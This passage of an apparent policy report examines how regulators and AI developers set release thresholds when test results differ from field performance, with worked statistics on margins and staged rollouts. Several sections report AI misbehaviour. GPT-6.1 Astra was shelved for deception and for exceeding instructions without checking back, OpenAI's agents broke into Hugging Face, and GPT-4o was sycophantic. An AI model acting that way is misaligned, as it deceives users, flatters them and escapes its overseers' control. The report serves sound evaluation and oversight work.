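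| AI companies' own policies | The company | Yes for dangerous abilities, unclear for misbehaviour | Stricter safeguards in case of doubt | Occasionally |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as "high-risk", including AI for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and safety components of some regulated products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as amended in July 2026, sets this rule but contains no numbers, so the provider chooses both the metrics and the pass mark. Providers may test in real-world conditions but don't have to.

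The article doesn't explain what makes a threshold probabilistic, and the same test result can pass under one reading and fail under another. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 test cases right and the pass mark is 85%. If the threshold applies to the observed score, the system passes. If the provider must be 95% confident that the true accuracy is above 85%, the system fails, because the confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The second reading allows for chance variation in the test score, but neither reading allows for a difference between the test cases and the cases in use.

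Chapter IX of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its life after release and evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. A provider could hardly ignore field accuracy far below its own pass mark, but the chapter doesn't require it to compare the two figures or to raise the next pass mark if the last test overestimated field performance. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could include both steps.

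The testing rule doesn't bind anyone yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. The law firm Cooley says legislators postponed the original dates, August 2026 and August 2027, mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt from the new rules unless their design changes significantly. The monitoring duties may start earlier for AI in certain regulated products. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists their start date as August 2, 2026, two years before the testing rule.

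*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied compliance questionnaires for nine AI systems. Experts found 37 shortfalls in total, and seven of the systems fell short in more than one area. The researchers' list of shortfall types includes having metrics but no absolute pass mark, testing only in the laboratory, and not monitoring the system in use. Nine systems are too few to show how common each type is.

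Driouich and colleagues also count "better than baseline" as a missing threshold. The Act's wording doesn't clearly rule out such a relative pass mark, and it has some merit, because a test can correctly show whether a new system is better or worse than the old one even when its estimate of performance is badly wrong. The drawback is that a system can pass by beating a poor baseline and still perform poorly.

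### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. The experts who led drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to write "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for large-scale dangers. For the main dangers, they define measurable tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may release the model only if they find the risk acceptable after applying a safety margin. The margin must allow for possible later gains in the model's abilities, the chance that people will get round its safeguards, and errors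 in the assessment itself. For assessment errors, the chapter's examples are tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

That phrase comes close to requiring companies to measure the gap between test results and field performance. A company whose past assessments had understated a risk would need a wider margin for the next model. In its report on each model, the company must describe the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for release would no longer hold.

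The chapter also lets a company express a risk either as a number or in a word such as "moderate" or "critical". If the company uses a word, nobody can later calculate how far off the estimate was. The company must confirm its criteria at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, but by then it may have seen many of the test results. It can revise the criteria later if it records how and why.

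The public mostly can't see how companies have applied the margin, because the detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office. No signatory appears to have published the size of its margin or shown how past errors determined it. METR (2025) offers companies a template based on the Code, with a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't show what any company does. However, OpenAI has published a comparison of forecast and actual misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, which is the sort of record a margin could be based on.

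### The FDA

In device trials without a comparison group, the usual pass mark is a performance goal, a fixed value that the result must beat. The eye-screening system IDx-DR met its sensitivity goal even though the confidence interval extended below that goal, so a device can pass without strong evidence that its true sensitivity is high enough. IDx-DR's goals also didn't cover the share of patients who get a result, which later showed the largest drop at the German hospital.

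Most AI devices don't have to meet such a goal, because their makers only have to show equivalence to an older device. Many of these devices have no clinical study on file.

The FDA's most distinctive rule lets a maker release planned updates to a device without a new application if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits this plan with the device, describing the planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and their likely effects. IntuitionLabs' *AI Post-Market Surveillance* (2026), a guide from a company that trains drug makers in using AI, dates the current version of this policy to August 18, 2025. It adds that EU guidance similarly does not count planned changes as substantial modifications if the original assessment covered them.

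Such a plan commits the maker to a test before the new version exists, which makes it hard to tailor the test to the result. The plan may still allow the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated, in which every update passed but accuracy fell, if it compares each update only with the previous version and not also with earlier ones.

The FDA's rules on performance after release are weaker. In January 2025 it proposed that makers describe in their applications how they would monitor a device in use, but IntuitionLabs notes that this guidance is still a draft and wouldn't be binding even if finalized. Makers have to report certain harmful events, but the agency can require a surveillance study only for some classes of device, and it must order each study individually. A device can therefore fall well below its performance goal in ordinary clinics without anyone being required to measure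 the drop.

### What AI companies require of themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published policies that list dangerous abilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, and define levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model that reaches one of these levels can still go on sale, so they are not pass marks in the ordinary sense. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

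The companies do allow for error in judging these abilities. Almost a month before that conclusion, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later tests showed that the caution was justified. In May 2025, Anthropic had likewise applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used early-warning tests to flag a model before it reached a dangerous level. In each case, doubt led to more protection, so a test that slightly understated a model's abilities would do less harm.

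A margin for ability doesn't cover misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or exceeding instructions, which OpenAI treats separately. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that even the company's own staff can't use a model that fails. OpenAI also tightened its alignment thresholds after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for them. This is one of the few known cases in which an incident led a company to change its pass marks. Judging whether the change was large enough would require the old and new thresholds.

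Anthropic seems to have relied more on judgement, at least for Mythos 5, when it put employees' preference for one version ahead of a slightly better alignment score. Companies can also reach opposite conclusions at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both may have been right, since they had different models and safeguards, but without a shared pass mark, outsiders can't tell.

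Companies acknowledge that their tests may not predict how a system performs in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) covers the limits of the company's fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and has a section on whether test results hold outside the test. Knowing about a gap helps with a release decision only if the company also adjusts the pass mark or the amount of evidence it requires.

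### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. Exceeding instructions is most dangerous when a model works without that help.

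The press accounts describe the failings but don't give a score or a pass mark. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones. That is consistent with a rule of "no worse than the last version", an absolute limit, or a judgement that the results looked bad overall. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had fixed the criterion before it saw the results.

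OpenAI could reveal a good deal about its release criterion without publishing it. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". If OpenAI published both models' scores on the tests it used to decide on release, and had not changed the pass marks in between, each pass mark that GPT-6.1 missed would lie between the two models' scores on that test.

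The decision shows that OpenAI's process can stop a commercially important model, but not that the tests predict behaviour in use, since the public will never use GPT-6.1. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The EU's Code leaves such decisions with the company, which only has to say whether outsiders such as governments have any influence on them.

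### Numbers or judgement?

The main alternative to numerical pass marks is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. On the day OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls them an "aspirational north star". The company wants structured safety documents before any major reinforcement learning run continues. It concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation is hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

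A numerical pass mark is harder to relax than a judgment that a risk is acceptable. If a developer publishes the number before testing, it can't quietly lower the standard when a launch date is close. A number can also be proved wrong. A developer that forecasts fewer than 20 cases per 100,000 conversations can compare the forecast with the rate in use and learn from any error, which is seldom possible with a judgment that the risk is acceptable.

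A pass mark covers only what someone thought to measure. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update because none of them measured it. A developer can add a pass mark after each such surprise, but the list will never cover problems that nobody has anticipated. A long list of passed tests may even make reviewers less willing to act on a vague suspicion.

A safety case can deal with this better because it must include an explanation of why the tests are relevant to the intended use. It can combine test scores with evidence about the system's design, the limits on who may use it and the monitoring in place. It may be the only option for very rare failures, because no practical number of tests would be enough. Waymo's reviewers already weigh twelve criteria together for similar reasons.

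The company that writes the argument usually wants to release the system. With enough freedom to weigh the evidence, it can find a reason to discount almost any bad result, and outsiders may be unable to tell what result would have stopped the release. The GPT-4o decision illustrates the risk, since OpenAI used its judgement to put users' approval ahead of expert testers' doubts. Independent reviewers would help, and so would stating in advance what evidence would defeat the argument. The Code partly addresses this second point by requiring companies to describe when their reasons for release would stop holding.

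A company can also use pass marks and judgement to limit each other, by letting judgement block a system that has met its pass marks but not approve one that has missed them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI adopted the rule that judgement can block a system that has met its pass marks. The ban on approving a system that has missed them is harder to keep, because a company can usually change its own pass marks.

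## How should a pass mark be set when test and field differ?

A developer or buyer should first decide how bad performance in use could get before it became unacceptable. The pass mark then has to be stricter than that limit, by enough to cover the usual test-field gap and the amount by which the gap varies. Some errors will still exceed any affordable margin, so the system should reach its users in stages. The procedure has seven steps:

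1. Name the field outcome and set a limit for it. Without a limit, nobody can say how large a gap is too large.
2. Choose the test metric closest to that outcome. Everything that lies between the two, such as a doctor's response to an alert, adds error that the margin has to cover.
3. Estimate the gap from earlier releases or other sites. One comparison can show that a gap exists, but it takes several to show how much it varies.
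4. Subtract the average gap and a margin from the test score, and go ahead only if the result still meets the limit. Fix the margin before testing, so that a disappointing score can't change it.
5. Release in stages, with stopping limits written down in advance. This restricts the damage from errors larger than the margin.
6. Compare the forecast with the result, using the same definitions and graders for both. Otherwise a change in measurement can look like a change in performance.
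7. Revise the margin for the next release, because each comparison adds to the record of how wrong the forecasts can be.

The limit in the first step can often be set by weighing two harms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of people who take it. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth giving only to people whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because at that risk it prevents a heart attack in 1% of people, which matches the rate of the side effect. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the limit would fall to 5%.

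### Forecasting for the next hospital

Suppose a hospital is considering the first Epic Sepsis Model, for which Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The 11 outside results that Patel and colleagues collected are 0.54, 0.56, 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72. Their mean is 0.648 and their standard deviation, s, is 0.063. Two different intervals follow from these numbers (n is the number of results):

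confidence interval for the mean = 0.648 ± t × s × √(1/n) = 0.61 to 0.69

prediction interval for the next hospital = 0.648 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = 0.50 to 0.79

The multiplier t is 2.23, a standard value that allows for estimating the spread from only 11 results.

The confidence interval shows where the average over many similar hospitals probably lies, but the hospital will get its own result, not the average. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, therefore recommend the prediction interval for judging how consistently a model works in new populations. Even with 100 hospitals and the same spread, the prediction interval would still be 0.52 to 0.77, while the confidence interval would shrink to 0.64–0.66.

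Hospitals should therefore base adoption decisions on the second interval, which includes 0.50, the AUROC of random guessing. By the same calculation, the next hospital has about a one-in-four chance of an AUROC below 0.60 and about a 6% chance of reaching the bottom of Epic's range.

These figures are rough and give every result equal weight, whatever the size of the study. Two of the results come from the University of Michigan and the other nine from a single hospital network, so the interval is probably too narrow for a hospital elsewhere. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues later measured the old version at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.84 at one of them, above the top of the interval. The choice of scale matters less. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* cites a simulation study that favoured converting such figures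 to log-odds before averaging them, which here gives an interval of 0.50 to 0.78.

The hospital could try to protect itself by requiring a higher score in the vendor's test. The middle of Epic's range is about 0.80, and the outside results averaged 0.15 lower. The margin would have to be about 0.27 to have a 95% chance of covering the gap at the next hospital. A hospital that needed an AUROC of 0.70 would have to require 0.97 from the vendor, which would rule out almost every product. When sites vary this much, it makes more sense for the hospital to test the model on its own patients.

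Adapting a model to each site can also reduce the variation. Snell and colleagues tested a model that predicts deaths from breast cancer. They defined good performance in a new population as a score of at least 0.7 on a measure like AUROC, which reflects how well the model ranks patients by risk, and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. The chance of good performance at a new site was 22% if the site used the model unchanged and 67% if it first adjusted the model's baseline risk to local patients. But for a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, the chance was only 3% even after this adjustment.

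### The choice of metric

Adding a margin to a pass mark doesn't help if the criterion measures the wrong thing. All four health systems that used the second version of the Epic model would have passed an AUROC mark of 0.80. But a hospital whose staff can examine at most about seven flagged patients for each true case needs a PPV of about 0.15. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, Michigan would fail this criterion because its PPV was 0.13, or nearly eight flagged patients per case, while the other three would pass.

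A stricter AUROC mark would not be a reliable substitute. A mark of 0.88, for example, would reject Oregon, which had an AUROC of 0.85 but the highest PPV of the four.

Net benefit is the general form of this reasoning. It credits a system for each true case it flags and charges it for each false alarm, at a rate that reflects how much harm a false alarm does. Vickers and colleagues compare it with net profit, in which a trader has to convert costs and income into the same currency before subtracting. The formula is

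net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

The exchange rate, w, comes from the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. If that risk is 15%, w is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18, which means that one true case is worth between five and six false alarms. These are the results for the four systems, calculated from the rounded figures that Wong and colleagues published:

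| Per 1,000 visits | AUROC | True cases flagged | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 25 | 163 | −4 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 38 | 112 | 19 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 21 | 58 | 11 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 11 | 39 | 4 |

Oregon's alerts have the same net benefit as 19 correct alerts and no false ones per 1,000 visits. At Michigan, the harm from false alarms slightly outweighs the benefit of true alerts, so on this measure the hospital would do better with no alerts than with this setting. MetroHealth has the best AUROC but a small net benefit, mainly because few of its patients have sepsis, which leaves less to gain.

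Requiring PPV to be above the lowest risk worth acting on is the same as requiring a positive net benefit. The net benefit formula also gives the size of the benefit, so a hospital can use it to compare a setting that catches more cases with one that raises fewer false alarms, which it can't do with PPV alone.

The answer depends on the limit set in the first step. With Michigan's results, a hospital willing to examine ten flagged patients per true case would get a net benefit of about 6 per 1,000 visits. Michigan could also raise its alert threshold and accept more missed cases. The formula has a weakness here too, because it counts an alert in full even when the patient's doctor already suspected sepsis.

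Four health systems are too few to forecast the positive predictive value at a fifth. The prediction interval runs from 0 to 0.42, so the fifth would learn little from the others' figures and would need to measure its own.

### A margin for failure rates

Forecasts of rare failures tend to be wrong by a multiple, so here developers should divide the limit by a margin instead of subtracting points from it. Suppose a chatbot developer decides that no tracked kind of misbehaviour may occur in more than 10 of every 100,000 replies, and bases its margin on its past errors. When Williams and colleagues simulated the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, the worst underestimate for the nine kinds of forbidden content was about fourfold (a forecast of 6.2 and an actual rate of 24.9). A fivefold margin would have looked sufficient, and it would require every forecast to be 2 or less per 100,000.

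GPT-5.4's forecast rate for calculator hacking, the misuse of a web browser for arithmetic, was 1.7, which would have passed. The actual rate was 35.2, three and a half times the limit.

A miss of this kind should not have been a complete surprise. If past and future errors arise in the same way, a new error is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so the chance that it will be worse than all n earlier errors is 1/(n + 1). After 18 forecasts (nine kinds of content in two releases), that chance is about 5%, and 20 new forecasts would on average include about one with a larger error than any before. The assumption is optimistic here, because calculator hacking was not among the nine kinds and forecasts for one release can share a fault.

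A wider margin would catch more misses but would also reject more forecasts that turn out to be harmless. In use, five of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour stayed under the invented limit for GPT-5.4. These are the results of applying different margins to the published forecasts:

| Margin | Highest forecast allowed | Kinds that pass | Passed, but over the limit in use | Refused, but under the limit in use |
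|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Twofold | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fivefold | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Sevenfold | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 21-fold | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The twofold margin catches an ordinary error, in which a kind of misbehaviour was forecast at 7.9 but had an actual rate of 12.3. Raising the margin to fivefold catches no more errors and rejects two more kinds whose actual rates were acceptable. A sevenfold margin would have caught calculator hacking, whose actual rate was 21 times its forecast, but would have missed the same 21-fold error on a forecast of 1. Only a 21-fold margin is sure to catch an error that large, and none of the 20 forecasts would have met it. A real developer would set a different limit for each kind of misbehaviour according to its severity, but would face the same trade-off.

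The developer could also require the previous model's actual rate to be under the limit. GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking was 11.0, so this rule would have blocked the release or at least prompted a closer look. But such a rule is easy to choose after seeing the results, and it can't detect new behaviour, such as calculator hacking when GPT-5.1 came out.

A margin in the pass mark can allow for ordinary errors that a developer has seen before. Developers need a staged release to find the rest while few people are using the system.

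After release, the developer adds the new forecast errors to its record. Nineteen of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of four, so a fivefold margin still covers them. The other was off by a factor of 21. OpenAI's researchers suspect the software that generated the simulated replies and have since replaced it. Before excluding that miss when setting the next margin, a developer in their position should replay the current model's conversations and check that the simulated and real rates agree.

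### Silent running

The safest first stage is silent running, in which the system processes live cases at the site where it will be used, but nobody acts on its output. This tests the system with the real equipment, data connections and mix of patients without affecting anyone's care.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. On images held back from its original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. When it ran silently on 150 new patients, its AUROC was 0.50, and it classified every kidney as needing surgery.

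The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and differed in which kidney was affected. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84 without any other information about the patient.

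That figure came from the same patients the team had used to find the fault, so they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 202 other patients, where the AUROC was 0.92. No reasonable margin would have allowed for the original fall to 0.50, and a larger test set from the original source would not have revealed the problem.

Silent running also shows how common the outcome is, which largely determines PPV. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports that patients deteriorated after 10.1% of X-ray examinations during silent running, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set. For a system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, that change alone would lower PPV from about 50% to 31%.

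Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers conduct these trials and what they measure. Silent trials also can't show how people will respond to the system's output, because users don't see it. Testing that requires some users to start using the system.

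### Small groups and stopping limits

In the next stage, the developer gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compares their results with those of similar users of the old version. The choice is random because volunteers, or one enthusiastic clinic, may get better results than everyone else would.

Software companies do this routinely. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two cases at Netflix. In one, a new version of the app made videos slower to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In the other, a fault stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Netflix's older method would have taken at least half an hour. AI developers will seldom detect problems this fast, because harmful replies and missed diagnoses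 are rarer than video starts and harder to recognise.

To catch problems quickly, a developer has to test the data repeatedly as they arrive, but an ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if it is used once. Each further test is another chance for a false alarm. Lindon and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which the two versions were identical and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations. A sequential test, which keeps the total false-alarm rate below 5% however often the data are checked, raised none.

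This makes the sequential test less precise than a test used once. Its margin of error at 5,000 observations is about twice as large under Lindon and colleagues' formulas, so it needs roughly four times as much data to reach the same precision. A simpler option for a developer who can wait is to plan five looks at the data and use a 1% false-alarm rate at each, which keeps the total rate at or below 5%.

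A developer who checks the results repeatedly can also make the opposite mistake, by widening the release on the first good day. The plan therefore needs a rule for declaring success as well as failure. Lindon and colleagues let a test end in the new version's favour only when the data show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance chosen beforehand. They also compare the whole range of waiting times instead of the average, because a longer delay matters most to users whose connections are already slow.

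A stopping rule based on a count of rare failures can be very simple. For the chatbot with a limit of 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the developer could give the new version to a small share of users and stop if graders find 20 cases within the first 100,000 replies. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of a false stop is about 1 in 300. At the real rate of calculator hacking, 35.2 per 100,000, the rule would stop the release more than 99% of the time, after about 57,000 replies on average. Checking after every reply adds no false alarms, because the count never goes down. After a full release with ten million replies a day, the same rate would produce about 3,500 cases a day.

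This rule compares the new version with a fixed limit. To compare the new version with the old one, a developer can use sequential tests such as those in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020). If both versions have the same number of users and fail equally often, each new error is equally likely to come from either. Lindon and colleagues note that this comparison remains valid even when usage rises and falls during the day.

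A stopping limit is useful only if it is specific. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that reviews widely recommend monitoring medical AI after release, but that standards for when to act and how often to check remain incomplete. The plan should state the value at which the release will be stopped, who checks it and who has the authority to switch the system off. It should also include measures that the developer did not use in training. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update included user ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training.

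### The cost of a stricter mark

Manufacturers have long faced the same trade-off when they inspect products with imperfect instruments. If they set the acceptance limit stricter than the true requirement, they accept fewer bad items but reject more good ones. In an international guide to such decisions, ISO/IEC (2012) calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. With AI, users bear part of the producer's risk too, because they lose whatever a rejected good system would have done for them.

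Suppose a program that checks prescriptions would prevent 400 serious medication errors a year across a country's hospitals if it works as well as it did in its test, and cause 600 a year if it doesn't. Releasing it everywhere at once does more good than harm on average only if the chance that it doesn't work as well is below 40%, or 400 / (400 + 600). But if it does work as well, about 33 errors that it would have prevented happen during each month of further testing.

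In a month's trial in 1% of hospitals, a bad program would cause half an error on average. The developer can therefore set a fairly lenient mark for entering the trial and a strict one for expanding beyond it, instead of using one mark for both. However, errors would be too rare in the trial to reveal a bad program, so the developer would need to track a more frequent warning sign, such as wrong advice that pharmacists notice and correct.

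Developers can also demand too much certainty. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. For example, if a traveler's records show that one bus route takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, a traveler in a hurry should take the first. This argument is sound if the estimates are unbiased. A developer's estimate for its highest-scoring system is usually too high, because the top score is partly luck, so the developer should correct for this before applying the argument.

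The people who set a pass mark can be under pressure to make it too lenient or too strict. A company loses money when it delays a product, which encourages a lenient mark. A regulator may be too strict, because the public sees the harm done by a bad system the regulator approved but not the benefits lost when it refused a good one. Writing down the estimated harm from each error makes either bias easier to notice.

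### Harms that are too serious to discover in use

Staged release works when the first few failures are tolerable, visible and reversible. Some harms don't meet those conditions:

- One event would be a disaster. If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, switching it off afterwards doesn't undo the harm.
- The developer can't withdraw the system. Once it has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so there is no small first stage.
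- The harm appears too late. A cancer that a screening program misses may not come to light for two years, long after a one-month stage has ended.
- The harm falls on people outside the trial. A model that breaks into other organisations' computers can affect millions of people even if only a few customers are using it.

Developers can sometimes account for harms that take a long time to appear. They can test a screening program on old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known, or keep the first stage of the release small until such harms have had time to appear.

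Waiting for evidence from a staged release doesn't help with rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. In a chatbot with ten million conversations a day, a release stage covering 1% of them would produce such a failure about once every 100 days. The first month would most likely pass without one, and full release would then produce about one a day. A developer facing such a risk should remove the dangerous ability or restrict who can use it before giving outsiders access. If it can do neither, it should not release the system.
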